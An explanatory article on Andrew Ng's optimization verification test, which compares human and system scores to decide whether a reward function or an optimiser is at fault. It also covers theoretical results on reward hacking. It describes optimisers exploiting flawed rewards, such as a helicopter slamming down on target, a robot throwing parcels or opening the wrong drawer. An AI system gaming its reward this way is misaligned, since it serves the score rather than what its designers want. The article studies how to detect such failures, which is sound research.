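# Human demonstrations as a reference point when the best behaviour is unknown

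## The comparison of a human's score with a system's score

The optimization verification test is a way to find out why a machine-learning system performs badly. It applies to systems in which one part scores every possible output and another searches for the output with the highest score. When the system's output is poor, either part may be at fault, and people cannot tell which from that output alone. The test compares its score with the score of an output that people judge to be better. The better output very often comes from a person, because in many tasks nobody knows the best possible performance but somebody can give a good one. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist at Stanford University, named the test and explains it with a problem from his own research, a helicopter that has to fly itself.

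### A helicopter that lands badly

Helicopter pilots train for engine failure by practising an emergency landing called autorotation, in which the pilot turns the helicopter's height into rotor speed. Abbeel, Coates and colleagues (2008) stress in *Autonomous Autorotation of an RC Helicopter* that the pilot has enough control to land safely only if the rotor is spinning fast enough. In *Machine Learning Yearning*, Ng (2018) describes a team that wants a learning algorithm to fly this landing.

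To define a good landing in numbers, the team first writes a scoring function, a rule that gives each trajectory T (the whole course of one flight) a score R(T). In reinforcement learning, where a system learns which actions bring high scores, this is usually called a reward function. A crash might score −1,000, and a safe landing some positive number that depends on its smoothness. The function also has to weigh a bumpy touchdown against a landing away from the chosen spot and a rough ride down. The learning algorithm, or optimiser, then searches for a policy that scores as high as possible. A policy is a rule that picks the movement of the controls for each situation the helicopter may be in, and each flight under it produces one trajectory.

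The team wants safe and comfortable landings, but the scoring function only approximates this quality. Ng remarks that good reward functions are hard to design, and that reinforcement-learning algorithms rely on many approximations and may miss the highest score. So when the finished system lands harder and less safely than the human pilot, the fault could be in the scoring function or the optimiser, and the team has to choose which to work on. Ng says in *MachineLearning-Lecture19*, the transcript of a Stanford class, that a team can easily lose a year or two by choosing wrongly.

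### Speech recognition, where people know the correct output

In the book, Ng introduces the test with an easier case. A speech recogniser scores an English sentence by estimating the probability that it is the correct transcription of an audio clip. Ideally it would score every sentence and output the one with the highest score, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 words there are 50,000^N sentences of N words, or roughly 10^47 sentences of ten words. Recognisers therefore use an approximate method such as beam search, which keeps only a fixed number of top candidates at each step and so can miss the highest-scoring sentence.

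Suppose someone says "I love machine learning" and the system writes "I love robots". Anyone who listens to the clip knows the right answer, so the team can score both sentences with the system's own scoring function.

If "I love machine learning" has the higher score, the scoring function ranked the two sentences correctly, but the search still returned "I love robots". Ng then advises improving the search, for example by widening the beam to keep more candidates. If "I love robots" scores at least as high, the scoring function failed to put the correct sentence ahead, so even a perfect search could not have singled it out, and the team should improve how the system learns its probabilities.

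A single error is weak evidence about what a team should work on for the next few months. Ng therefore has the team go through the errors in its development set, the examples it uses to make decisions about the system but not to train it. For each error, the team compares the two scores and records whether the scoring function or the search was at fault. In his illustration, which uses invented figures, 95% of the errors come from the scoring function and 5% from the search. Even a perfect search would then remove only about 5% of the errors, so this team should not spend its time on the beam search.

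The same comparison works for any system that learns an approximate scoring function and then searches approximately for its maximum. Ng calls this a very common "design pattern" in AI, and his other example is a program that translates Chinese into English. Machine translation researchers call the two faults search errors and model errors, and have counted both in real systems.

### The helicopter, where people know only a better output

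Nobody can write down the correct engine-off landing the way a listener can write down a sentence. Many landings are safe, and finding the best one is the problem the team gave the optimiser. But the team has a pilot who lands better than the system. The pilot's flight can serve as a human reference, meaning a human performance that people judge better than the system's without knowing whether it is the best possible. The team records the flight, applies the reward function to it, and checks whether R(human) > R(system).

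Suppose the pilot's landing scores 70 and the system's scores 55. The reward function then ranks the landings as people do, but the learning algorithm has reached only 55, although a flight that scores 70 exists. If the system could have flown the pilot's landing, there is an optimiser shortfall of at least 15 points, which is the gap between the highest score available and the score the system reached. Ng concludes that the reinforcement-learning algorithm is worth working on.

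If the scores are reversed, with 55 for the pilot and 70 for the system, but the system's landing is still worse, there is a scoring error, meaning that the scoring function rates a worse output at least as high as a better one. Perhaps the function gives the exact landing spot so much weight that a jarring touchdown on the mark outscores a soft one two metres away. Further training would raise a score that already ranks these two landings wrongly, so Ng tells the team to rework the reward function until it captures the trade-offs of a good landing. When such an error is severe, the optimiser may find an exploit, an output with a high score and low true quality.

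Ng notes that the pilot's landing, unlike the correct transcription, is merely good. He writes that the test still works with any output better than the system's, "even if it is not the 'optimal' output". Neither conclusion requires knowing the perfect landing. To show that the optimiser stopped short of the maximum, the team needs one flight with a higher score, which does not have to be the highest. To show that the scoring function misjudged a pair of flights, the team needs to know which was better, and it knows that the pilot landed better than the system.

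The reference can also be another algorithm. In Stanford University's *MachineLearning Lecture11*, the transcript of another of his classes, Ng runs the same test on a spam filter. The team would like to use logistic regression, a simple and fast classifier, but a support vector machine, a different kind of classifier, works better. In his slides' example, logistic regression misclassifies 2% of spam and 2% of legitimate mail, which is far too much legitimate mail to lose. The support vector machine misclassifies 10% of spam but only 0.01% of legitimate mail. True quality here is a weighted accuracy in which legitimate mail counts for more, but logistic regression is trained to maximise a different quantity, J.

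The team computes J for both classifiers. If the support vector machine has the higher J, logistic regression has failed to maximise J, and more training steps or a better training method should help. If the support vector machine has the lower J but filters spam better, J is the wrong objective. Ng tells the class that he very often sees people try ever more elaborate optimisers when the objective is the problem. The spam filter is easier to test than the helicopter in one respect, because a formula measures its true quality, while the helicopter test relies on people's judgement that the pilot flew better.

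### The lecture version, with a simulator as a third suspect

The version that Ng taught at Stanford before he wrote the book is closer to how engineers build such a controller. In his slides, *Advice for applying Machine Learning*, the team first builds a simulator of the helicopter, in which the learning algorithm can crash any number of times. The team then chooses a cost function, in the simplest case J(θ) = ‖x − x*‖², the squared distance between the helicopter's position x and the desired position x*. The policy θ is the set of numbers that determine the controller's behaviour, and the algorithm searches in simulation for the θ with the lowest cost. Because a higher cost means a worse flight, every inequality points the opposite way from those in the book.

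Again the controller flies much worse than the human pilot. Ng reasons from three assumptions:

1. The simulator is accurate.
2. The reinforcement-learning algorithm controls the helicopter in simulation so as to minimise J.
3. Minimising J corresponds to correct autonomous flight.

If all the assumptions held, the controller would fly well on the real helicopter. It does not, so at least one is false, and Ng uses three checks in a fixed order to look for it.

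The team begins by watching the controller fly in simulation. If it flies well there and badly outdoors, the problem is in the simulator: the algorithm and the cost function together produced good flight in the world they had, and the real world differs from it. If the controller flies badly in simulation too, the team works out the cost of the human pilot's flying. Where J(human) < J(system), the pilot has achieved a lower cost than an algorithm whose whole task was to lower it, and the fault is in the algorithm. Where J(human) ≥ J(system), the algorithm has done at least as well as the pilot on cost and still flies worse, and the team should change the cost function. (The slide has "maximizing" for "minimizing" at this last step, a slip that Ng corrected in class.)

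The order matters because a bad simulator can produce the same result as a bad optimiser. Suppose an algorithm finds the best possible policy for an inaccurate simulator. Outdoors, this policy flies poorly and scores worse than the human pilot. A team that went straight to comparing the scores would start to repair an algorithm that had worked perfectly. The two-way test in the book leaves out this possibility, which is not rare. When a student asked what had turned out to be wrong with the helicopter, Ng answered that it changed all the time but was quite often the simulator. He also warned against assuming so in advance, because one could write a whole doctoral thesis on a better helicopter simulator and gain nothing if the fault lay elsewhere.

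Later in the same course, Ng went through the checks again using a reward, where higher is better, and explained how a team can score a human's flying. The team records the states that the helicopter passes through while the pilot flies and adds up the reward. It then does the same for the learned controller and compares the averages. This does not require knowing the pilot's policy, which nobody could write down. Ng allows the flights to be real or simulated. It seems wise to use the same setting for both, since comparing a simulated flight by the system with a real flight by the pilot would bring the simulator's errors back into the comparison. In practice, Ng's team did not very often ask its pilot to fly in the simulator.

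Ng told the students that these particular checks applied only because the team was lucky enough to have an amazingly good pilot. A student suggested a possible cause missing from the list, hardware that distorts the control signals before they take effect. Ng agreed that he had seen this happen on other robots and could not think of a good check for it on the spot. The test can attribute a failure only to the parts that its user has thought to list.

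### What the Stanford team did with its pilot

The helicopter that lands badly in the book is a teaching example. The real one landed well, and the published work of Ng's group describes using human demonstrations to make the repairs that the test recommends.

*An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight* (Abbeel, Coates and colleagues, 2006) describes a loop for improving the simulator that resembles the first of Ng's checks. The team recorded a human pilot, fitted a model of the helicopter to the recordings, found a controller that worked in simulation, and tried it on the real machine. If it failed, they used the data from the failed flight to fit a better model. They never needed more than three rounds.

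The reward function took more judgement. It had 24 features, among them the squared errors in position and speed and the squared changes in the control inputs, and the helicopter flew well only with the right balance between them. The team recorded a pilot's flight and used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from an expert's behaviour. The weights that the method proposed along the way were often unsafe to fly, so the researchers adjusted them by hand, raising or lowering those for the features in which the system's flight differed most from the pilot's. The process settled after a few rounds. The team thus used the pilot's flight to decide what the function should reward, as well as to find faults in it.

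*Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning* (Abbeel, Coates and Ng, 2010) reports 25 engine-off landings by a radio-controlled helicopter, all gentle and without damage. For the aerobatic manoeuvres, the team typically collected about ten demonstrations from an expert pilot and kept the better half. Each of these was still imperfect in its own way, so an algorithm used them to estimate the flight the pilot had been trying to make. The resulting controllers flew as well as the pilot and often better. Once a controller flew better than the pilot, the pilot's flights could no longer serve as the better output that the test requires.

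### Human error as a bound on the lowest achievable error

Ng uses human performance in a similar way for tasks in which a system is either right or wrong. Suppose a system makes errors on 10% of cases and a person on 2%. The lowest error rate that any system could achieve may be unknown, but it cannot be above 2%, because a person has achieved that. The system therefore has at least 8 percentage points of avoidable error. Similarly, the highest achievable score may be far above the pilot's, but it cannot be below it.

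It follows that the best human performance makes the most useful reference. Ng's example is the diagnosis of X-ray images, with these illustrative error rates:

| Who reads the images | Error rate |
|---|---|
| A person with only basic training | 15% |
| A junior doctor | 10% |
| An experienced doctor | 5% |
| A small team of doctors who discuss each image | 2% |

He takes 2% as the estimate of the lowest achievable error. The true figure could be lower, but 5% and 10% are certainly too high, since the team of doctors does better. How much the choice of reference matters depends on how good the system is. At 40% error, a comparison with any of the doctors shows that the system can improve a great deal. At 10% error, a comparison with the junior doctor would suggest that no improvement is left, while a comparison with the team shows that at least 8 points remain. The same applies to a system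 that flies a helicopter. While it keeps crashing, an average pilot is a good enough reference, but once it lands as well as the average pilot, only an expert can show what is missing.

The bound also helps us avoid expecting too much of a system. Ng describes a speech recogniser that gets 15% of its training clips wrong. If people can transcribe nearly all the clips, the system has much room to improve. If noise makes 14% of the clips unintelligible even to people, the system is within about one percentage point of the best error rate anyone can expect, and more work on its training performance would gain little.

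An error rate, unlike a score, measures true quality directly, so the gap between a system's error rate and a human's shows how much the system could improve. It does not show whether the optimiser or the scoring function limits the system. To locate a fault in a system with several stages, Ng compares each stage with a person. A self-driving car might detect other cars, detect pedestrians and then plan a path. For a fair comparison, the person who stands in for the planner sees only the positions from the two detectors, as the planner does, and not the camera images. If every stage matches a person given the same inputs and the car still drives far worse than a human driver, Ng concludes that the design is flawed. The planner may lack information that a driver uses, such as the position of the lane markings.

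Ng (2025) also applies the idea to AI agents. In *Improve Agentic Performance with Evals and Error Analysis, Part 2*, he considers an agent that searches the web and writes a report. He advises its builders to read the record of every step and find the step whose output is most often materially worse than a person's.

When a system's overall score passes the human score, people usually remain a useful reference for some inputs. Ng imagines a speech recogniser with an error rate of 8% on a set of noisy recordings where people have an error rate of 10%. People may still be better at very fast speech, and their transcripts of those clips remain a valid target. For other tasks, people are not a good reference even at the start. Hardly anyone can predict the stock market, and nobody can confidently name the best book to recommend to a stranger, so a team building a system for either task has no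 obvious person to compare it with.

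## What the comparison proves and what it leaves open

The optimization verification test assumes that the human output has higher true quality than the system's, Q(human) > Q(system), and then compares their scores, S(human) and S(system). Either result supports a definite conclusion, but a narrower one than the advice that comes with it.

Suppose that S(human) > S(system). Let S_max be the highest score among all the outputs that the system could have produced. If the human's output is one of these, S_max is at least S(human), and therefore

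S_max − S(system) ≥ S(human) − S(system) > 0.

The left-hand side is the optimiser shortfall, so the shortfall is at least as large as the human's lead in score. The two scores do not show how much larger it is. The derivation does not use Q, so even a terrible output would prove a shortfall if it scored higher than the optimiser's. The premise about quality matters for the advice, because closing the gap is worthwhile only if higher scores bring better outputs.

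If instead S(human) ≤ S(system), then S misorders this pair. S may still rank every other pair correctly, and the system may be at the maximum of S or far below it. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, recommend the same comparison for the reward functions of self-driving cars. They point out that one misordered pair shows that a reward function is flawed, but not how severely, unless people strongly prefer one of the two drives.

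### A correct verdict and a hidden exploit

Consider four possible helicopter landings, with invented numbers. The team has seen only the human's landing and the system's.

| Landing | True quality Q | Score S |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 10 | 85 |
| Human | 8 | 70 |
| System | 5 | 60 |
| Exploit | 1 | 95 |

Since 70 > 60, the test correctly shows that the optimiser is at fault, with a shortfall of at least 10 points. The real shortfall is 35. But the highest-scoring landing is the exploit, perhaps a violent touchdown on exactly the right spot, so a perfect optimiser would lower quality from 5 to 1. The comparison could not reveal this serious error in the score because S ranks the human and the system correctly, which means a score that passes the test may still be unsafe to maximise.

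A modest improvement in the optimiser could well have helped. Suppose the system at first produces its usual landing 60% of the time, the human's 30%, the ideal 9% and the exploit 1%. Let a search of strength η multiply each probability by e^(ηS), where S is the score, and rescale the results to add up to one. Average quality is 6.3 without any search, 7.3 at η = 0.1, 6.1 at η = 0.2 and 1.5 at η = 0.5. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, prove that for searches of this kind, average quality rises with η exactly when score and quality are positively correlated under the search's current probabilities. The human's landing and the system's usual one are only two of the possible outputs, and a strong search may hardly ever return either.

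Bakshi and Bose also measured the effect on a simulated robot arm. Their planner samples 256 candidate plans around a policy copied from demonstrations and favours those with the highest scores. One scoring model learned from 300 comparisons by one of the researchers, who matched the true ranking on 97.6% of the pairs where they made a choice. The arm opened a drawer in all 20 runs with the gentlest search, but never with a much harder search on the same scores.

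### A wrong score with the right maximum

If we remove the exploit and raise the system's score to 75, the ideal landing scores 85, the system 75 and the human 70. By this test, the score is at fault, and S does rank the system's landing above the better human one. But the ideal landing has the highest score, so a better optimiser would raise quality from 5 to 10 without any change to the reward function. The recorded landings don't show that the optimiser is 10 points short of the ideal score.

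In both versions of the example, the score and the optimiser are both faulty, but the test can reveal only one of the faults. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (2019) found both kinds of fault in a real translation system. The search missed the highest-scoring translation for more than half of the sentences, and these misses often kept the system from returning an empty translation, which the model had scored highest.

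### When the tally of errors is sound

Ng concludes from his invented tally that better search would remove only about 5% of the errors. This follows if the task has only one correct output. When that output scores lower than the system's, even a perfect search cannot return it, because a perfect search returns something that scores at least as high as the system's output. Apart from ties, better search can therefore repair only the errors in which the correct output scored higher, and it may not repair even those, since a third output could outscore both.

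*Reproducing and Dissecting Denoising Language Models for Speech Recognition* (2025) reports such a tally for a model that corrects a speech recogniser's transcripts. The model scored the correct transcript higher than its own output in at most 1% of sentences. The correct transcript was not the model's top choice in roughly 19–40% of sentences, depending on the method and the test set. Better search should therefore help very little. On the test set with the most errors, keeping 64 candidates instead of one cut the counted search errors from 0.88% to 0.07% of sentences, but the word error rate fell only from 4.70% to 4.46%. The count misses some search errors, as a footnote acknowledges, because nobody knows the highest probability for a given input. These missed errors don't matter here, because finding a wrong sentence with an even higher score would not correct the transcript.

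The proof fails when the reference is merely better, because other outputs can also be good. If 100 landings all resembled the version without an exploit, the tally would attribute every failure to the score, even though a perfect optimiser would fix them all. If they all resembled the version with the exploit, the tally would attribute every failure to the optimiser, even though a perfect optimiser would make every landing worse.

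Symbolic integration lies in between, since each problem has a definite right answer that can be written in many ways. *Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models* (2021) examines a neural network that writes the integral of a formula. In 91.6% of the network's failures on one set of problems, the stored correct answer scored lower than the network's answer, and the paper concludes that perfect search would not fix these failures. Strictly, this does not follow, because another way of writing the correct integral might score higher than both.

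Another experiment in the same paper avoids this gap. The researchers kept 500 candidates for each of a set of simple problems. On the problems where no candidate was correct, the top one had an average probability of 0.94. The probabilities of all possible outputs add up to one, so an output with a probability above one half must have the highest score. If that output is wrong, the scoring is at fault, and no reference is needed to prove it.

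A conversational prompt usually has far more good replies than a calculus problem has good answers. *Investigating Label Bias in Beam Search for Open-ended Text Generation* (2020) found that a dialogue model gave its own replies much higher scores than replies written by people, and inferred that better search for the highest-scoring reply is unlikely to help. That may be right, and the empty translations make it plausible. But a person's reply is only one of many good ones, so its low score does not show that the highest-scoring reply is bad.

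### The premises

Each verdict of the test rests on several premises, and the two verdicts do not need the same ones.

| Premise | To show that the optimiser fell short | To show that the score is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The human's output is better | Not needed, but the advice depends on it | Needed |
| The system could have produced the human's output | Needed | Not needed |
| The score is meaningful on human behaviour | Needed | Needed |
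| The numbers reflect typical performance, not one lucky run | Needed | Needed |
| The difference in score exceeds the noise | Needed | Needed |

People can easily tell a crash from a soft landing, but they judge subtler differences less reliably. Bakshi and Bose checked people's judgements against a known reward. Crowd workers who compared clips of two simulated walking robots agreed with the reward's ranking on 73% of pairs for one robot and 64% for the other, with 10–15% ties. When the two researchers compared clips of the robot arm without knowing which was which, they agreed with the reward's ranking on about 97% of the pairs where they picked a winner.

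This matters when the judge and the score disagree, because either may be wrong. Suppose the score orders 90% of pairs correctly and its mistakes are independent of the judge's. If the judge is right on 73% of pairs, the score is wrong in only 23% of their disagreements, so a team that trusts the judge will mostly be trying to fix a reward function that ranked the pair correctly. If the judge is right on 97% of pairs, the score is wrong in 78% of their disagreements.

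A higher human score points to a fault in the optimiser only if the system could have reached that score. A pilot may see from the moving grass that a gust is coming, while the controller receives only position and speed. If no controller with those inputs can score above 60, a system at 60 has reached its maximum, and it would be wrong to blame the optimiser because the pilot scored 70. The same mistake can arise when the pilot has more time or finer control than the system. Ng removes the difference in information by comparing a planner with a person who sees only the planner's inputs.

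A team can also use a reference that the system itself produced. *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (Berseth, 2025) compares the best run that a learning algorithm achieved during training with the average performance of the policy it learned. The best runs were two to three times better, and they were evidently achievable because the system had produced them. The comparison also helps to show where in the optimiser the shortfall arises. A large gap means that the algorithm found good behaviour but failed to learn it, while a small gap means that it never found any. Berseth concludes that failure to learn is often the larger problem. Unlike a human pilot, this method cannot reveal a good landing that the system has never found.

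Berseth's definition of the best run assumes that the same actions always earn the same score. When luck affects scores, the best run will beat the average even if the policy has nothing left to learn. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 1,000 runs typically lies about three standard deviations above the mean. A pilot's best landing is a biased reference for the same reason.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how a single run can mislead. A safe drive scores 10 and a crash scores −50. A policy that drives safely nine times out of ten and otherwise crashes averages 4, but a single run will probably score 10. A team comparing policies should therefore average both quality and score over many runs of each policy.

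The learned score may not be meaningful on human behaviour, because people often behave unlike the system and a learned scoring function may give arbitrary numbers for behaviour unlike its training data. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained a reward function for a small grid world in which an agent earns 1 for reaching a goal block and 0 otherwise. The function gave the right numbers in familiar situations, but it had learned to check whether a goal block was still visible, since the agent covers the block on reaching it. When the researchers removed the block, the function returned nearly 1. When they added a second block and the agent reached one of the two, it returned nearly 0.

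The score of a human run through such a situation would not measure the run's quality. But a score that is badly wrong about a reference can still be good enough to optimise. In this case, policies trained on the faulty function did almost as well in the world with two goals as policies trained on the true reward.

Ng counts a tie against the score, but if the score has only a few levels, such as pass and fail, ties are common and may show only that the scale is coarse. Scores can also be noisy. If landing scores have a standard deviation of 15, the difference between two single landings has a standard deviation of about 21, so a 10-point lead is weak evidence. With 20 landings each, the difference between the averages has a standard deviation of about 5, and the same lead is fairly good evidence.

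### When the system catches up with the human

The premise that the human is better becomes less useful even before it becomes false. As the system approaches the pilot's standard, its landings become harder to tell from the pilot's, and judges make more mistakes. Once the system is at least as good as the pilot, the test can no longer separate the two faults.

Suppose that, in the world with the exploit, the system's landing has quality 9 and score 80. This beats the pilot's landing, which has quality 8 and score 70, and the score ranks the two correctly. The ideal landing is still better than the system's, and the exploit still has the highest score, but we can't learn either fact from the pilot's flight. If the pilot had the higher score instead, the lower bound on the shortfall would still hold, but trying to close the gap would be a mistake, because the pilot's landing would be the worse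 one.

Ng observes that progress is usually slower on problems where machines already surpass people, because people struggle to find examples that the algorithm clearly gets wrong. The team can look for a better pilot, or for conditions in which the pilot still outperforms the algorithm. Otherwise, the team needs a different source of evidence.

### The case for using it anyway

Ng offered the test as a guide to what a team should try next. In his book he writes only that it "can indicate whether it is more promising" to improve the optimiser or the scoring function, and in his slides he warns the class that some of what he will say is debatable. The test also takes very little extra work, because the only new thing the team needs is a recording of the pilot.

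The common alternative is to train a policy on the reward function and watch what it does. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) object in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that this cannot show whether the learned reward function fails to reflect what people want or the optimiser fails to maximise it. The human's score adds evidence about which of the two has failed.

Repeating the test also corrects many of its mistakes, though the team takes a less direct route to the faults. In the world with the exploit, the team improves the optimiser until the helicopter slams into the ground with a score of 95. The pilot's 70 is now the lower score, so the test points to the reward function. In the world without the exploit, the team reworks the reward function until the pilot outscores the system, and the next comparison points to the optimiser.

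This works only if somebody notices when quality falls. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle of several drawers, using a reward model that judges camera images. The robot's success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate at which it opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9. A team that tracked only the success rate would have seen only the improvement.

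### Adding more comparisons

Most of the repairs use more outputs than one human performance. Muslimani and colleagues have a person compare many trajectories, or many policies, and measure how well the reward function's ranking agrees. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is

σ = (P − D) / √((P + D + X)(P + D + Y)),

where P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function order the same way, D the number they order oppositely, X the number that only the reward function ties and Y the number that only the person ties. A value of 1 means complete agreement and −1 complete disagreement. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), a follow-up, applies the same formula to a person's choices between pairs of trajectories. In a study with 11 practitioners, access to the coefficient raised their success rate at choosing reward functions that trained good policies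 by 41%.

The four landings form six pairs. The score orders three correctly and gets all three pairs with the exploit wrong, so σ = 0, which is a clear warning. But if nobody thinks to include the exploit, the score orders all three remaining pairs correctly and σ = 1. In the version where the system scores 75 and no exploit exists, σ is only 1/3, although a perfect optimiser would find the ideal landing. The coefficient counts every pair equally, whereas a strong optimiser is affected mainly by errors near the top of the score.

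It therefore makes sense to include outputs known to be bad. Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Of nine published reward functions for automated driving, one of them for a racing game, seven gave the crash the higher total reward.

They also calculated how much crash risk each reward function allows, by finding the chance of success, p, at which driving and staying parked have the same average score. With the scores in the example from Muslimani and colleagues, 10p − 50(1 − p) = 0 gives p = 5/6, so driving scores higher on average as long as the car crashes on fewer than one trip in six. Under all nine reward functions, a car that crashed as often as a drunk driver aged 16 or 17, by the researchers' rough estimate, would score at least as well by driving as by staying parked. A team can run these checks before it trains anything.

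People can anticipate a crash, but may not anticipate the exploit that an optimiser will find. Luo and colleagues look for possible exploits among the failures the system produces before training. Their reward model scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but when the failure was opening the wrong drawer, the figure was 54%, barely above chance. Their rule predicts that training will make an outcome more frequent if its average score is higher than that of the outcomes it can replace. Opening the wrong drawer scored well above the many attempts that achieved nothing, so the rule predicted that it would become more frequent. The rule's predictions held in all nine studies in which the researchers tried it. The check covers only failures that already occur before training.

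A team that does not fully trust a score can also limit how strongly it optimises for that score. Bakshi and Bose consider a search that starts with equal weights on N candidates and shifts weight to those with high scores. If quality and score are in the same units, the gain in quality differs from the gain in score by at most σₑ × s, where σₑ is the standard deviation of the score's errors across the candidates and s measures how far the weights have moved from equality. Picking the highest-scoring of 256 candidates gives s = √255, about 16. If the scores follow a bell curve, the winner's score is only about three standard deviations above the average, so a gain in quality is certain only if the errors vary less than about a fifth as much as the scores do. With more candidates, s grows much faster than the winner's lead, and the guarantee disappears.

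Their remedy is to stop the search at the point that maximises the guaranteed gain. They estimated the size of the errors from 100 pairs of candidate plans, ranked by true return. On a real robot, a person would have to judge the pairs. On two tasks with the robot arm, the rule kept 86–94% of the return of the policy copied from demonstrations. This makes it the safest of the fixes they tried, though it is cautious where search would help. It cannot detect a bias that the score shares with the person who ranks the pairs. Labelling trajectories that the planner had produced helped most, as this applies people's judgement to the outputs that the search favours.

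## Theorems on rewards and imperfect demonstrators

Each comparison a team adds can expose some faulty reward functions. Theorists have asked how much of this evidence is needed to show that a reward function is safe to maximise, both when people rank policies and when a program infers the reward from a person's behaviour. Almost any imperfect reward function puts some pair of policies in the wrong order, however many pairs the team has already checked. But an imperfect demonstrator can still guarantee a minimum standard of performance if the team knows which features of the behaviour matter.

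### Rankings of policies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare a true reward function, which measures true quality, with a proxy, the reward function that the system maximises. Let J_true(π) and J_proxy(π) be the average totals that a policy π earns under each. The two functions are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ with

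J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) < J_true(π′).

A proxy is unhackable over a set of policies if switching from one policy in the set to another never raises the proxy score while lowering true quality. An unhackable proxy can still give equal scores to policies of different quality, or different scores to policies of equal quality.

Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot follows a fixed plan, because no plan scores higher on it than another plan that cleans more rooms. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms.

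Even the better proxy fails once the robot may act at random. A robot that always cleans the kitchen has a true total of 1 and a proxy total of 0. A robot that cleans the attic nine times out of ten, and otherwise does nothing, averages 0.9 on both. The proxy ranks the second robot higher, although its true total is lower.

The main theorem generalises this. When the set contains all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two functions gives every policy the same total. The argument is simplest for policies that can flip a coin at the start and remember the result. If the functions are unhackable, some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both. The totals can be rescaled so that the best policy gets 1 and the worst gets 0. If a third policy then gets 0.8 from the true reward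 and 0.6 from the proxy, a policy that follows the best one with probability 0.7, and the worst one otherwise, gets 0.7 from both. It beats the third policy on the proxy but loses to it on the true reward, so the functions are hackable. They are therefore unhackable only if every policy gets the same rescaled total from both.

Skalse and colleagues extend the proof to policies that cannot remember the result of a coin flip. The proof also covers the set of all policies whose reward is within a fixed amount of the best, so the result still holds when bad policies are excluded. But if the system can choose only from a finite list of policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward.

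The optimization verification test checks a single pair of policies. If the human is better but the system scores strictly higher, that pair proves the score hackable, though a tie does not. If the human scores higher, the theorem implies that some other pair is almost certainly misordered. A team can know this about any approximate score before running the test, so it is more useful to ask whether the optimiser is likely to reach a misordered pair and how much quality it would lose.

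Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" for similar reasons. The definition counts every good behaviour with a low proxy score against the proxy, even one that training would never reach. Their example is a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. They also stress that a hackable proxy does not necessarily lead to hacking.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw and colleagues, 2024) proposes a definition of reward hacking based on a reference policy, which can be typical human behaviour. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour, and it is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. In the paper's traffic simulation, where the true reward favours shorter total commute time, a policy counts as hacking if commutes take longer than under typical human driving. *Repairing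 Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts the same threshold and notes that it is less strict than the definition of Skalse and colleagues.

This threshold separates two cases that the verification test can confuse. Among the four landings in the earlier example, the exploit scores highest but is worse than the pilot's landing, so the score does not meet the threshold. Without the exploit, the ideal landing scores highest, so the score meets the threshold even though it ranks the system above the pilot. But a team can apply the threshold only if it knows how good the highest-scoring policy is, and it usually learns this after training.

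### Low error and high regret

Many teams learn a reward function from data and check its average error on similar data. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025), Fluri, Lang and colleagues prove that low error can coexist with high regret, the true quality lost by following a policy instead of the best one.

Suppose a warehouse robot can carry a parcel to a van, leave it on the shelf or throw it, with true rewards of 10, 0 and −10. Of 1,000 recorded examples, 599 show carrying, 400 show leaving and one shows throwing. A learned reward function gives the right values for carrying and leaving, but 12 for throwing. It is wrong by 22 points on one example in 1,000, so its average error is only 0.022. A policy that maximises the learned reward throws every parcel, and its regret is 20, the highest possible.

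The optimiser made the robot throw the parcel every time, although throwing was rare in the examples and so had almost no weight in the average error. A small enough average error would have prevented this. For throwing to score as high as carrying, the errors on the two actions must add up to at least 20 points, which makes the average error at least 0.02. An average error below 0.02 would therefore have guaranteed that the robot carried the parcel. If only one example in a million showed throwing, the average error would have to be below 0.00002 to guarantee this.

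Fluri and colleagues prove both halves of this in general. For given data that cover all the possibilities, a low enough error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed level of error, regret can be high for some realistic data. The problem can persist when training penalises the policy for moving away from a reference policy, a common precaution with language models.

As with the exploit among the four landings, comparing the robot with a person who carries parcels exposes the error only after training, when the robot scores 12 and the person scores 10. McKinney, Duan and colleagues study a related failure in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, where a learned reward function works for the policy trained alongside it but fails when researchers reuse it to train a new policy.

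### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning, which the Stanford team used for its helicopter, starts from a person's behaviour instead of rankings. In its basic form, the method treats the expert's behaviour as optimal and searches for rewards that would make it so.

The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the condition that Ng and Stuart Russell derived for a world with finitely many states. Suppose that the expert takes action a₁ in every state, and let R list the reward of each state. The expert's behaviour is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

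(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

P_a is the table of probabilities of moving between states after action a, I is the identity matrix, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. The product (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R is the long-run value of each state to someone who always takes a₁. The condition therefore requires a₁ to lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to. A reward of zero everywhere meets the condition, and so does the sum of any two rewards that meet it.

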